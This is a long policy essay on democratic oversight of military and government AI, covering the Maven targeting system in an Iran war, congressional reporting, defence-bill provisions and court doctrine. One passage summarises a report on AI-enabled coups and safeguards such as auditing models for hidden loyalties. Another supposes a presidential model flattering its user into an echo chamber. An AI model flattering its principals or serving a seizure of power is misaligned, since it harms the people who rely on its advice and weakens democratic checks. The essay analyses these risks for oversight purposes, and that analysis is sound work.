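Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the work evenly, each has 72 seconds per decision.

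The Iran campaign ran more slowly than that. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the average over the first 38 days was about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. That fits a CSIS estimate, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Stanley testified that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to coordinate targets across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The "seconds" presumably refer to one step, such as matching a target to an aircraft.

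The table lists these intervals beside the deadlines for telling Congress. Just Security names the War Powers reports, which presidents send Congress about military action, as one model for reporting on AI. In June, Representative Yassamin Ansari's *Report on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conduct of Military Strikes* (2026) proposed requiring the defense secretary to explain how the military had used AI in Iran.

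| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Army's goal for one targeting decision | 3.6 seconds |
| Average gap between targets, first day of the Iran war | 86 seconds |
| Average gap between targets, first 38 days | 4 minutes |
| First War Powers report to Congress | 48 hours |
| Ansari's proposed report on AI in the Iran strikes | 60 days after the bill becomes law |
| Periodic War Powers reports | 6 months |

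Even if Ansari's proposal had become law the day she filed it, the report would have arrived five and a half months after the first strikes. Reports to Congress have nearly always come after the event, with or without AI, but AI increases how much can happen first. Within 48 hours, the military could strike about 2,000 targets at the war's opening pace, compared with about 200 at the earlier capacity that CSIS implies.

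Patel also points out that notices are designed for separate events, such as a single covert operation, whereas a battlefield command system runs all day. Congress would therefore have to specify which AI-assisted decisions require a report. Speed is a problem for courts too, because a judge can forbid something an agency is about to do, but once the agency has done it, the people harmed have to seek a remedy, which is harder to win against the federal government and may not undo the damage.

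Legal review happens inside the military and can be much quicker. Commanders are responsible for limiting civilian casualties and get advice from judge advocates, lawyers within their commands (KTVZ). At the pace in Iran, 1,000 targets a day, review would take 167 hours if a lawyer needed ten minutes for each target, and 14 lawyers could cover that in 12-hour shifts. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, the military would need 167 lawyers working at once, or fewer if most of the decisions were dismissals. So legal review was feasible at the pace in Iran but probably would not be at the Army's goal.

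Software may already be doing part of that review. Maven can reportedly apply automated legal reasoning to the grounds for a strike, and in March House Democrats asked the defense secretary what role AI had played in "making legal determinations" in Iran (Common Dreams). If lawyers mostly confirm the software's output, having enough of them doesn't guarantee a real check.

The best defence of Maven's speed is that it need not reduce the time people spend thinking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On his figures, if software cut the collecting to one minute, a 100-minute task could take four minutes and still leave the analyst three minutes to think. CSIS therefore concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them worse.

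That is true of the software, but commanders choose how to use the time it saves, and in Iran they used it to strike more targets. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that AI companies' promises about fully autonomous weapons distract from tools like Maven, which leave a human in charge but make oversight harder and enter service without transparent testing.

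On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them pupils. American officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* blames outdated intelligence rather than AI, and says people had checked the target against satellite images and intelligence reviews. If that is right, Minab is evidence against relying on human approval, because people approved the target and missed the mistake. It is unclear whether more time would have helped them catch it.

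A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would require human oversight of lethal force from AI-enabled weapons, and would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI (Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026)). Checking an independent source would probably help more than requiring another person's approval, though that source could also be out of date.

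### The double black box

The inner box in Ashley Deeks's "double black box" is the AI model. A large language model contains billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on data, and its code contains no rule such as "treat trucks near this building as suspicious" that a user could look up. The outer box is classification, which determines who may see the model's recommendations.

Overseers can sometimes cope with secrecy or opacity alone. Independent researchers can test a public model even if nobody fully understands it. The NSA's alert list was secret, but its method was simple enough for any judge to follow. But when a secret programme relies on an opaque model, the few people allowed to see it may get no explanation, and the researchers who could study it can't get access.

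As a result, Deeks writes in Just Security, it becomes harder to tell whether a tool operates lawfully or whether a policy based on predictions of unknown quality was sensible. Deeks adds that after an error, investigators have to divide the blame among the people who built the system, trained it and relied on it. Drawing on Deeks's book, Patel notes that even the government's own lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, particularly when a contractor trained it. That matters because Justice Department lawyers caught the alert-list problem in 2009.

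Some parts of Maven are much easier to check than others. Its image-recognition software draws a yellow box around an object in a drone video, and an analyst can look at the picture and decide whether the object is a truck. The software that proposes aircraft for a strike relies on factors such as distance, fuel and time, which someone could recalculate. The work of language models is harder to check. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns across thousands of detections. An analyst can't confirm a claim about intentions by looking at a photograph. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If those estimates are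 right, the part of Maven that is hardest to check also accounts for much of its speed.

People's reasoning can be hard to see into too. McNamara chose General Dynamics to build the TFX with little written analysis, and officials often invent good reasons after the fact. In one respect a model is easier to investigate than a general, because an investigator can give it the same data again, change one detail and see whether the answer changes. But she needs an exact copy of the model and its inputs, which the agency controls. A committee can question a general under oath, and he can lose his job for lying. For a classified model, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than opacity, since it prevents the tests that would partly make up for the opacity.

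Congress has barely tried to open either box. In March, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not know enough about AI in the Iran strikes to tell whether a person approved every one. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he told NOTUS (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, wanted classified briefings, while the Republican Rob Wittman was confident that a human always decides. An officer could tell Rogers whether a person approved every strike without explaining how any model works. Patel, following Deeks, suggests that Congress has shown little curiosity partly because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

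The Pentagon is selective about what it reveals. It has announced Maven's user numbers, its speed and the targets it helped to hit, but Stanley's written testimony contains no error rate. In the spring, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven was performing in Iran. Deeks hopes that foreign allies can act as a further check, because they know something about American tools and the United States needs their help. NATO allies use Maven, so their officers may know more about its mistakes than most members of Congress do.

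### The president or the agencies

Rozenshtein argues that if AI weakens outside checks, the president gains most, more than the security agencies. Four of the five mechanisms he describes expand what a president can do. AI gives foreign enemies better ways to attack, so once-temporary emergencies, and the powers that come with them, could become permanent. Software could detect every breach of a law, so officials would no longer have to choose which ones to pursue. The government could flood public debate with personalised messages. Secret AI operations could finish before Congress heard of them.

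Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism would end officials' practical autonomy by checking their work against the president's preferences. He thinks a president can deal with 20 or 30 issues at most and has to leave everything else to officials. He imagines a model, "TrumpGPT", trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. It would supply a presidential opinion even on subjects the president may never have thought about, such as wetland permits or organic labels. The president would occasionally check a sample of its answers to keep it accurate.

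In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) agrees that AI could concentrate power in the president, but he thinks the larger change would come from sending information up to a single model that only the Oval Office uses. The president would see one interface, connected to separate AI agents for defence, diplomacy or legal analysis, each working from classified and unclassified data. DiNapoli asks what Kennedy would have done with such an adviser in the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks presidents will inevitably want one, since company executives and the president's own subordinates already use AI to weigh decisions.

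The simple delegation model from the economics of bureaucracy, with the president in the legislature's place, helps separate the two arguments. A leader delegates when b² < L − A, where b is how far the agency's aims differ from his own and L and A measure his errors and the agency's. TrumpGPT would reduce b, so generals and analysts would still make decisions, but largely the ones the president would have made. DiNapoli's Oval Office model would reduce L, so the president would know more and decide more himself. Either way an agency loses independence, but DiNapoli's model would also take away the expertise that Weber thought let officials outlast kings.

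The Iran war offers some early evidence for DiNapoli's version. According to Stanley, Maven gives the same view of operations to soldiers in the field, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president. A president who can look at the campaign himself doesn't have to wait for his generals to summarise it. The public doesn't know whether President Trump has used Maven to choose or reject a target.

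Agencies would still have one advantage, because any model the president uses would depend on their data. Soviet ministries defended themselves by controlling the figures the central government saw, and an American agency could send the Oval Office well-written reports that leave out its failures. DiNapoli also worries that the model might flatter the president and leave him in an echo chamber. A president who mistook flattery for analysis could become easier for agencies to manage.

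Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency rules, which don't legally bind the president. DiNapoli finds some limits that do bind him, including the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and the law that preserves presidential records. He suggests that Congress could fund a president's AI model only if its prompts, outputs and logs are kept, though a president might still claim executive privilege over his conversations with it. He also asks whether the Constitution allows a president to delegate his judgement to a machine.

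Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the most extreme argument about AI reducing the number of people needed, in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, but they argue that AI able to outperform top human experts could remove that need. Leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officials might then seize power with few accomplices, even in an established democracy. The report concerns systems far more capable and independent than Maven, so the experience in Iran is weak evidence for or against their argument. Its proposed safeguards include auditing models for hidden loyalties, sharing advanced models among several institutions and buying critical systems from more than one supplier.

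### Logs, refusals and slow organisations

AI could strengthen oversight by leaving a much fuller record than people do. Analysts used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven puts the target, the weapon options, the order and the result in one interface, so it could record who approved a strike, what they had seen and how long they took. An inspector with those records could pick 400 of the 13,000 Iranian targets at random and look for hasty approvals. If 5% of the sample turned out to be hasty, the true share would very likely be between 3% and 7%. Reviewing the sample at half an hour per target would take one person about five weeks. No inspector could have reconstructed McNamara's thinking that way. The records help oversight only if the agency has to keep them and cannot decide who reads them.

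Designers could also build models that refuse unlawful orders, an idea O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and others call "law-following AI". This would change the earlier calculation about whistleblowers, because 2,000 copies of one model behave much like a single person. If the model refuses an order, nearly every copy will refuse, and an agency that depends on it can't simply switch to a more willing copy. If the model obeys, or if someone removes the refusal, no copy will object. Human staff are individually less reliable, but a government can't change how all 2,000 of them behave with a software update.

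Someone also has to decide what the law requires of a law-following model. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of the NSA's surveillance programme, which the White House wanted to continue. Such a model would have had to follow one side, and the president's lawyers would presumably have written its instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise the problem and ask whether Congress should reform the office that issues the executive branch's legal opinions. They also ask how to build limits that a commander can't easily override and an enemy can't exploit, for instance by hiding weapons wherever the model refuses to strike.

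Another reason for doubt is that governments change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but also as needing serious reform. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, saying that even AI with general human abilities would not produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

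Maven's early history supports them. The project started in 2017 and took nearly a decade to reach its present scale, with engineers working alongside soldiers and improving the software in 90-day cycles. In April 2025, government auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its larger plan for connecting the military's command systems. Most GenAI.mil users do office work with it, which leaves the chain of command largely unchanged.

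Progress then sped up when the war began. The number of Maven users doubled between January and September, and in March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make it a permanent budget programme by the end of the fiscal year. Committees and courts also change slowly, with no war pushing them to move faster, and an adoption gap can widen even while both sides move slowly. The delay helps overseers only if they use it to hire the staff and obtain the legal rights they would need to read Maven's records.

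## Legislatures: budgets, reports and their own analysts

Congress learns much of what it knows about the Pentagon from reports it requires by law. The department received 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). The requirements cover subjects from acquisition risk to the air defence of Guam, and some are for a briefing instead of a document. Until recently each one took a lot of staff time, so the department had a reason to argue against new requirements and to write no more than it had to.

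### Reports that take five hours to write

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed that AI could cut a report to Congress from 200 staff hours to five. He said he loads all the papers into the model and has it write the draft (Rogelberg 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). Earlier that year Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said he had asked a short-staffed team to produce a report, telling them to "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can" (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman did not name the report, and the praise came from the people who had made it.

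In the remarks Rogelberg quotes, neither man mentions anyone checking the finished text against the source papers, though presumably somebody reads each draft before an official signs it. The department did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

Faster drafting doesn't reduce the time it takes to read a report. If each of the 1,429 requirements took 200 hours, the department would need about 137 full-time staff to write the reports. At five hours each, it would need three or four. If a committee aide needs four hours to read a report carefully, reading them all still takes about three people. If the aide needs 20 hours to check one properly, tracing the main figures and looking for what is missing, checking them all takes 14. The department used to spend ten times as many hours writing a report as an aide would need to check it thoroughly, and it could now spend a quarter as many. Apart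 from Michael's figures, these hours are guesses, and his report may have been unusually slow to write, but checking would also have to become much faster for the balance to stay the same.

The hours no longer spent on reports also had some value, because staff who spent five weeks on a subject knew it well enough by the end to answer questions at a hearing. An official who signs a draft produced in five hours may know little more than the draft contains. Members of Congress may also order more reports once the department stops complaining about the work, which would give their own aides more to read.

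A committee with a fixed number of aides could check a random sample of reports. Checking 50 reports at 20 hours each would take one person about half a year, and if the department didn't know which 50 the committee would pick, it would have a reason to check them all. If a model can write a report from a set of documents, Congress could also require the department to hand over those documents, and aides could use them to answer their own questions. The department would reasonably object that working papers contain private advice to senior officials, but it could withhold those papers and disclose that it had done so.

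The best argument for AI drafting is that a late report can be worse than a machine-written one, because a report on a weapon is of little use to a committee that has already written that year's bill. GAO found delays in the department's reporting, and Glassman's team was short-staffed, so some reports probably arrive sooner now.

Writing is only one cause of delay, though, and cutting it from five weeks to an afternoon would leave the others in place. GAO also found that officials tracked their requirements in separate systems and delivered most reports on paper. The Pentagon is also slow to clear documents it did not write, such as the draft reports GAO sends it for comment and for reviews of sensitive or classified content. In 2024 the sensitivity reviews took 54 days on average and the security reviews 74, against a deadline of 30, GAO told Congress. Between May and November of that year,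 the department also missed 25 of 38 comment deadlines that GAO had already extended.

Nobody has published evidence that reports to Congress now arrive on time. Such evidence would be hard to produce because there is no good baseline. GAO found in 2022 that the department kept little data on how well its reporting process worked.

### What the 2026 act required

Congress puts most of its rules on military AI into the annual defence authorisation act, since it is one of the few bills that pass every year. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which tell the department to adopt AI faster. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the main provisions. The spending limit in the last row comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence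 Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

| Section | What it requires | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | A steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI | Set up by 1 April 2026; report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| 1533 | A team to write a standard assessment for AI models and apply it to major systems | Team by 1 June 2026; standard by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 |
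| 1534 | A task force on isolated environments where staff can try out AI | Set up by 1 April 2026; briefing by 1 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI systems and the contractors who supply them | Status update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1061 | Notice to Congress of any waiver of the policy on autonomous weapons | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1509 | A framework for guiding investment in the plan to connect the military's command systems | Limit on the plan's funds until the secretary provides it |

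Outsiders can seldom tell whether the department has met these requirements, because the briefings and updates go to congressional committees in private. The steering committee is the clearest example. As of 30 June, three months after the deadline, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed. The act doesn't require the department to announce it, so it may have been meeting privately. But Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only every three months, so it could meet as few as three or four times before it has to produce a policy on the most advanced AI.

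The timetable in section 1533 is slow. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave security agencies 120 days to rewrite their procedures for buying new models, while the team that is supposed to set standards for those purchases has until the following June. No major system needs an assessment until January 2028, two years after the act passed. Basumallik and colleagues concede that Congress sometimes sets unrealistically short deadlines.

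The section also defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year, which leaves out some of the systems that most need checking. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users, but a model that helps 20 people choose targets would not, nor would one that only a few senior commanders use. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess these smaller systems.

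Section 1061 is a better example of a legislature learning from experience. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the rules for an urgent military need. The authorisation act for fiscal 2024 required the department to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The next year's act added annual reports on approved weapons, and the 2026 act added the waiver notices, which must be unclassified and give reasons. The department still need not tell anyone when it extends a waiver beyond its original period. All three duties also begin only after the department has acted. For example, NSPM-11 ordered it to rewrite the directive by early September,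 but it had up to 30 days after the change to brief Congress.

### The 2027 bill

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act, and the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own on 10 June (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026; Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the text the two sides had negotiated. Neither chamber had voted on it, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to fund the government beyond that Friday (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

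The final text has 4,110 pages, and the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. A member reading a page a minute would need more than 68 hours to finish it. The bill is named after Mike Rogers, the chairman who said in March that he wasn't looking for detail on how AI had chosen targets in Iran.

The Senate committee's version went furthest on military AI. It would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law, so that no secretary could drop it by rewriting a directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The department would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would hold reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, though the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep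 AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

If the final act keeps the record-keeping rule, that rule will matter more than the phrase about human judgment, because an inspector can check whether a record exists. But the committee assigned the testing of these systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The looser House version gave the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and required procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues suggested that a detailed law like the Senate's should expire after a year or two, so that Congress would have to revise it as the technology changed. Section 702 shows that an expiry date is useful, but that an agency can easily carry on past it.

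But the same Senate bill orders a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. It also asks GAO to study whistleblower protections in the department and its use of nondisclosure agreements. If AI reduces the number of people who know enough to object, that study could help outsiders more than some of the bill's AI provisions would.

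### Which limits on money have worked

Congress has had its clearest successes when it could name what it didn't want to fund. In 1968 it refused to fund the Navy's version of the F-111, which never entered service. The authorisation act for fiscal 2019 effectively stopped the government using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which officials can physically check for. The 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using the Chinese model DeepSeek, with waivers for research and some security work.

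Surveillance software is easier to rename or move. In 2003 Congress cut off Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data, and closed the office that ran it. Newspapers had covered the project for months, and the ban named it. But the same appropriations law let work on similar tools continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, and part of the research carried on where far fewer people could see it. A ban on a particular use of AI would face the same difficulty, because one model can do many jobs and outsiders cannot tell the forbidden one from the others.

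Congress can also hold money back until the department delivers something. Eight months after GAO found that the plan for connecting command systems had no framework, section 1509 limited the plan's funds until the secretary produced one. The limit gave the department a financial reason to follow GAO's recommendation, which GAO could not enforce. Nobody was willing to set such a condition for the steering committee, which may explain why it is hard to tell whether the committee exists.

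The Senate's 2027 version applies the idea to individuals by restricting officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). This is a shrewd choice because a cancelled trip hurts only the official who is late, whereas withholding money from a weapon can hurt the soldiers who need it, and everyone expects Congress to give way in the end. A thin document may still satisfy any such condition, and with AI the department can now write one that looks thorough.

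These limits depend on the money coming through the ordinary process. The Senate's appropriators can still rearrange a defence budget. In November they recommended almost exactly the total the president had requested, about $1.07 trillion, but put some $92 billion more than he wanted into areas such as munitions, drones and shipbuilding, so they must have taken a similar sum from elsewhere. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash". The administration wants $350 billion of that kind through reconciliation. The authorisation bill leaves that money out, and conditions in the ordinary bills may not apply to it.

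### What members without a majority can compel

On 29 October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin of the Judiciary Committee and Robert Garcia of the Oversight Committee, wrote to President Trump about his use of AI chatbots. According to news reports, he spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president. Raskin and Garcia also raised the strike on the Iranian school and an incident in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified, which they thought could have started a war with China. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the White House's contracts with AI companies, its security measures, any past incidents, and how it keeps records of its prompts and the answers (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations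 questioned by House duo*).

The letter could not compel any of this. Raskin and Garcia were in the minority, and the power to subpoena belongs to committees, which the majority controls. Garcia could, however, use section 2954 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1928. It lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from an executive agency, and says the agency "shall" supply it. The law covers the Pentagon but probably not the president's own office. It is also unclear whether a court would enforce it. A federal appeals court let a group of Democrats sue under it in 2020, but the members later dropped the case and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023.

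A letter from a member of the majority isn't binding either. In March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to the defense secretary to stress the importance of the AI steering committee (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026)). He asked for a briefing for staff within 60 days. Nearly four months later there was still no public sign of the committee.

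The October letter may be more useful from January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and Raskin and Garcia would normally become chairmen with subpoena power. In the letter they argued that prompts and answers are presidential records, which the law requires the White House to preserve, so nobody there can later claim not to have known that Congress wanted them. Even with subpoenas, they may wait a long time. The Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not answer its questions until June 2021.

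Similar records exist, or should exist, for the Pentagon's reports to Congress. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI prompts and results if they rely on them in official business, but lets each agency decide when it has done so. If the Pentagon decides that an AI-written draft was only a convenience, it need not keep the prompts, and the committee may never see what the official asked the model to emphasise or leave out.

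Democrats achieved much more through the defence bill than through letters. The Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority put the text into its own draft, and the committee finished its work two days later. The compromise protects Americans less specifically against domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals did. Still, a minority can change the rules for the whole department by offering finished legal text for a bill that has to pass.

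### The money for analysts

The president's fiscal 2027 budget requests $58.5 billion for AI-related investments at the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). That is nearly 60 times the budget of Congress's three analytical agencies, which together cost about $1 billion a year. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave GAO roughly $812 million, the Congressional Research Service $136 million and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) $70 million. These agencies have to cover the whole government, and only a small share of their staff work on military technology. The two armed services committees have fewer than 100 staff each, who also write the annual bill, prepare hearings and vet nominees.

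Congress's position is less hopeless than the ratio suggests. Much of the $58.5 billion will presumably buy chips, data centres and weapons, and Congress can oversee those purchases without matching them, just as GAO audits fighter aircraft without owning any. It needs enough people who know which questions to ask, and they would cost little by Pentagon standards. One-thousandth of the AI request would pay for an office nearly as large as CBO.

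Several groups have proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. The strongest argument for reviving it is that it stood by its paper on missile defence when the Pentagon objected. But its major studies often took a year or two, and the Pentagon would replace a frontier model several times before a two-year study of it appeared. GAO has also run a technology assessment team since 2019, so a new office would partly duplicate its work. A small office that answered committees' questions within weeks would add more than a revival of the old one. It could have told the drafters of section 1533 what a threshold of 500 users would leave out. It would also need a legal right to obtain data from agencies, as CBO has, or it would have to judge the Pentagon's systems from the Pentagon's own promotional material.

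Technical staff with security clearances would help sooner, and ten of them might cost $2.5 million a year. Recruiting them would be hard because committees pay far less than AI companies do, and even the Pentagon struggles to compete for them. A clearance also doesn't guarantee access. In 2003 the White House kept Senator Rockefeller from consulting his own committee's staff about the NSA's secret surveillance. To have technologists examine a targeting system, Congress would have to require by law that any briefing on an AI system be open to at least one technical aide.

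House staff already have licences to use an ordinary chatbot for unclassified work. A model that could read classified reports might do more for oversight than any other tool discussed here. It could compare this year's report with last year's, list legally required information missing from the report, and track which of the 1,429 requirements are overdue. That would reduce the 20 hours needed to check a report and offset some of the advantage that agencies gain from drafting one in five hours. A model several months behind the best would probably be good enough.

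If congressional committee staff used a model on an agency's servers, the agency might be able to see every question they asked and learn exactly what they were investigating. From 2009, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee read millions of CIA documents for a study of the agency's detention and interrogation programme, using a network that the CIA had set up for them. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched the committee's side of that network. To avoid this risk, Congress would have to keep the machine in its own secure rooms and have its own administrators run it.

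Congress would also need reports that AI tools can read. Most reports were still reaching it on paper in 2022, and scanning a classified document can take longer than reading it. One sentence in next year's authorisation act could require the Pentagon to deliver every mandated report as searchable text, with its source papers attached unless an official gives written reasons for withholding them.

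## Courts and suppliers' contract limits

A judge can order an agency to stop using a system immediately, which no congressional committee can do. But judges act only when someone sues, and that person must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Standing is hard to show when the injury comes from a secret file or a classified model.

### Proving harm from a secret file

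The leading case on military files about civilians is *Laird v. Tatum*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1972. After the Detroit riots of 1967, the Army expected presidents to send it into American cities again, so it began collecting information on people who might cause disorder. Most of the information came from newspapers and the police, but Army agents also attended public meetings and reported who spoke and how many people came. Intelligence headquarters at Fort Holabird, Maryland, stored the reports in a computer and sent them to bases around the country. In January 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, exposed the system in a magazine article that described nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators.

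Arlo Tatum, who ran an organisation advising conscientious objectors, sued along with other activists. They argued that the files frightened people out of speaking and assembling. The Court ruled against them by five votes to four because they could not show that the files had done them any specific harm or were about to. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that their approach would make judges "virtually continuing monitors of the wisdom and soundness of Executive action", a job he thought belonged to Congress. William Rehnquist voted with the majority, although as a Justice Department official he had told a Senate subcommittee that private citizens could not bring such a suit. If he had stepped aside, the tie would have let the case go ahead. Pyle's article achieved more than the lawsuit, because the Army had cut the programme back after the publicity.

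*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) concerned Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged it on the day it took effect, because they regularly spoke to people the NSA was likely to target. The Court, again by five to four, required the plaintiffs to show harm that was "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito listed five steps that would all have to happen: the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use Section 702 rather than another authority, get the surveillance court's approval, intercept the contacts' messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own messages among them. If each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be 33%. At 95% each, it would be 77%, which a judge could still call uncertain.

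The government had assured the justices that someone would be able to challenge Section 702, because prosecutors must tell defendants when evidence comes from surveillance under that law. But prosecutors had not been telling them, and the Justice Department did not change this practice until October 2013. AI could make the duty easier to avoid. If a model searches intercepted messages and suggests a suspect, and agents then build the case from ordinary records, the department has to decide whether the evidence still "derives" from the surveillance, and the defendant would not know about that decision.

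A false label in a database may not count as harm in court. The credit bureau TransUnion used software that compared customers' names with a Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and the software wrongly flagged 8,185 people who later sued as a group. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose flags had reached other businesses could claim damages and that the other 6,332 could not. By that reasoning, someone an agency's model ranks as suspicious probably has no case until somebody acts on the ranking. Even then, the person may see only a refused visa or a longer search at the border, and either could have many causes.

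### Secrets and deference

The state secrets privilege may still keep evidence from a plaintiff who can show harm. The privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the families finally obtained a copy about half a century later, it contained little about the equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance.

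The privilege can also end a case. In 2017 a federal appeals court let the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proceed with a challenge to the NSA's collection from internet cables, because the foundation had so much traffic that the agency had very likely copied some of it. Four years later the same court dismissed the case because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing secrets. A 1978 law lets judges examine surveillance evidence in private, but the Supreme Court held in 2022 that this procedure does not displace the privilege.

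In a case about an AI system, the state secrets privilege could cover the model's identity, instructions, error rate and logs, which are nearly everything an expert would need to show that the system had made a mistake. A judge willing to review evidence in private could read an accident report in an afternoon, but she would need a technical adviser with a security clearance to understand a model. Unlike the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, ordinary courts have no standing panel of such advisers.

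Judges also defer to the executive on military questions, or refuse to answer them. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to hear a claim by the family of two Yemenis killed in a 2012 drone strike, because it would have had to second-guess a military decision. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but she asked who would check the executive if judges would not, and called congressional oversight "a joke". Courts would probably also refuse to hear a claim by the families of the children killed in the school at Minab, whether or not AI had helped choose the target.

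### Location records

The Supreme Court's latest ruling on bulk data favoured privacy. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, the police obtained a "geofence warrant" that required Google to supply information about phones near the scene around the time of the robbery. On 29 June 2026 the Court held that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, because people reasonably expect records of their phones' locations to stay private (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). The vote was 6–3, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people keep this protection even when they opt into Google's location history (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

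A 2018 ruling had covered days or months of records from phone companies. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the new question as whether a few hours of data from a technology company deserve the same treatment. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in this case was specific enough.

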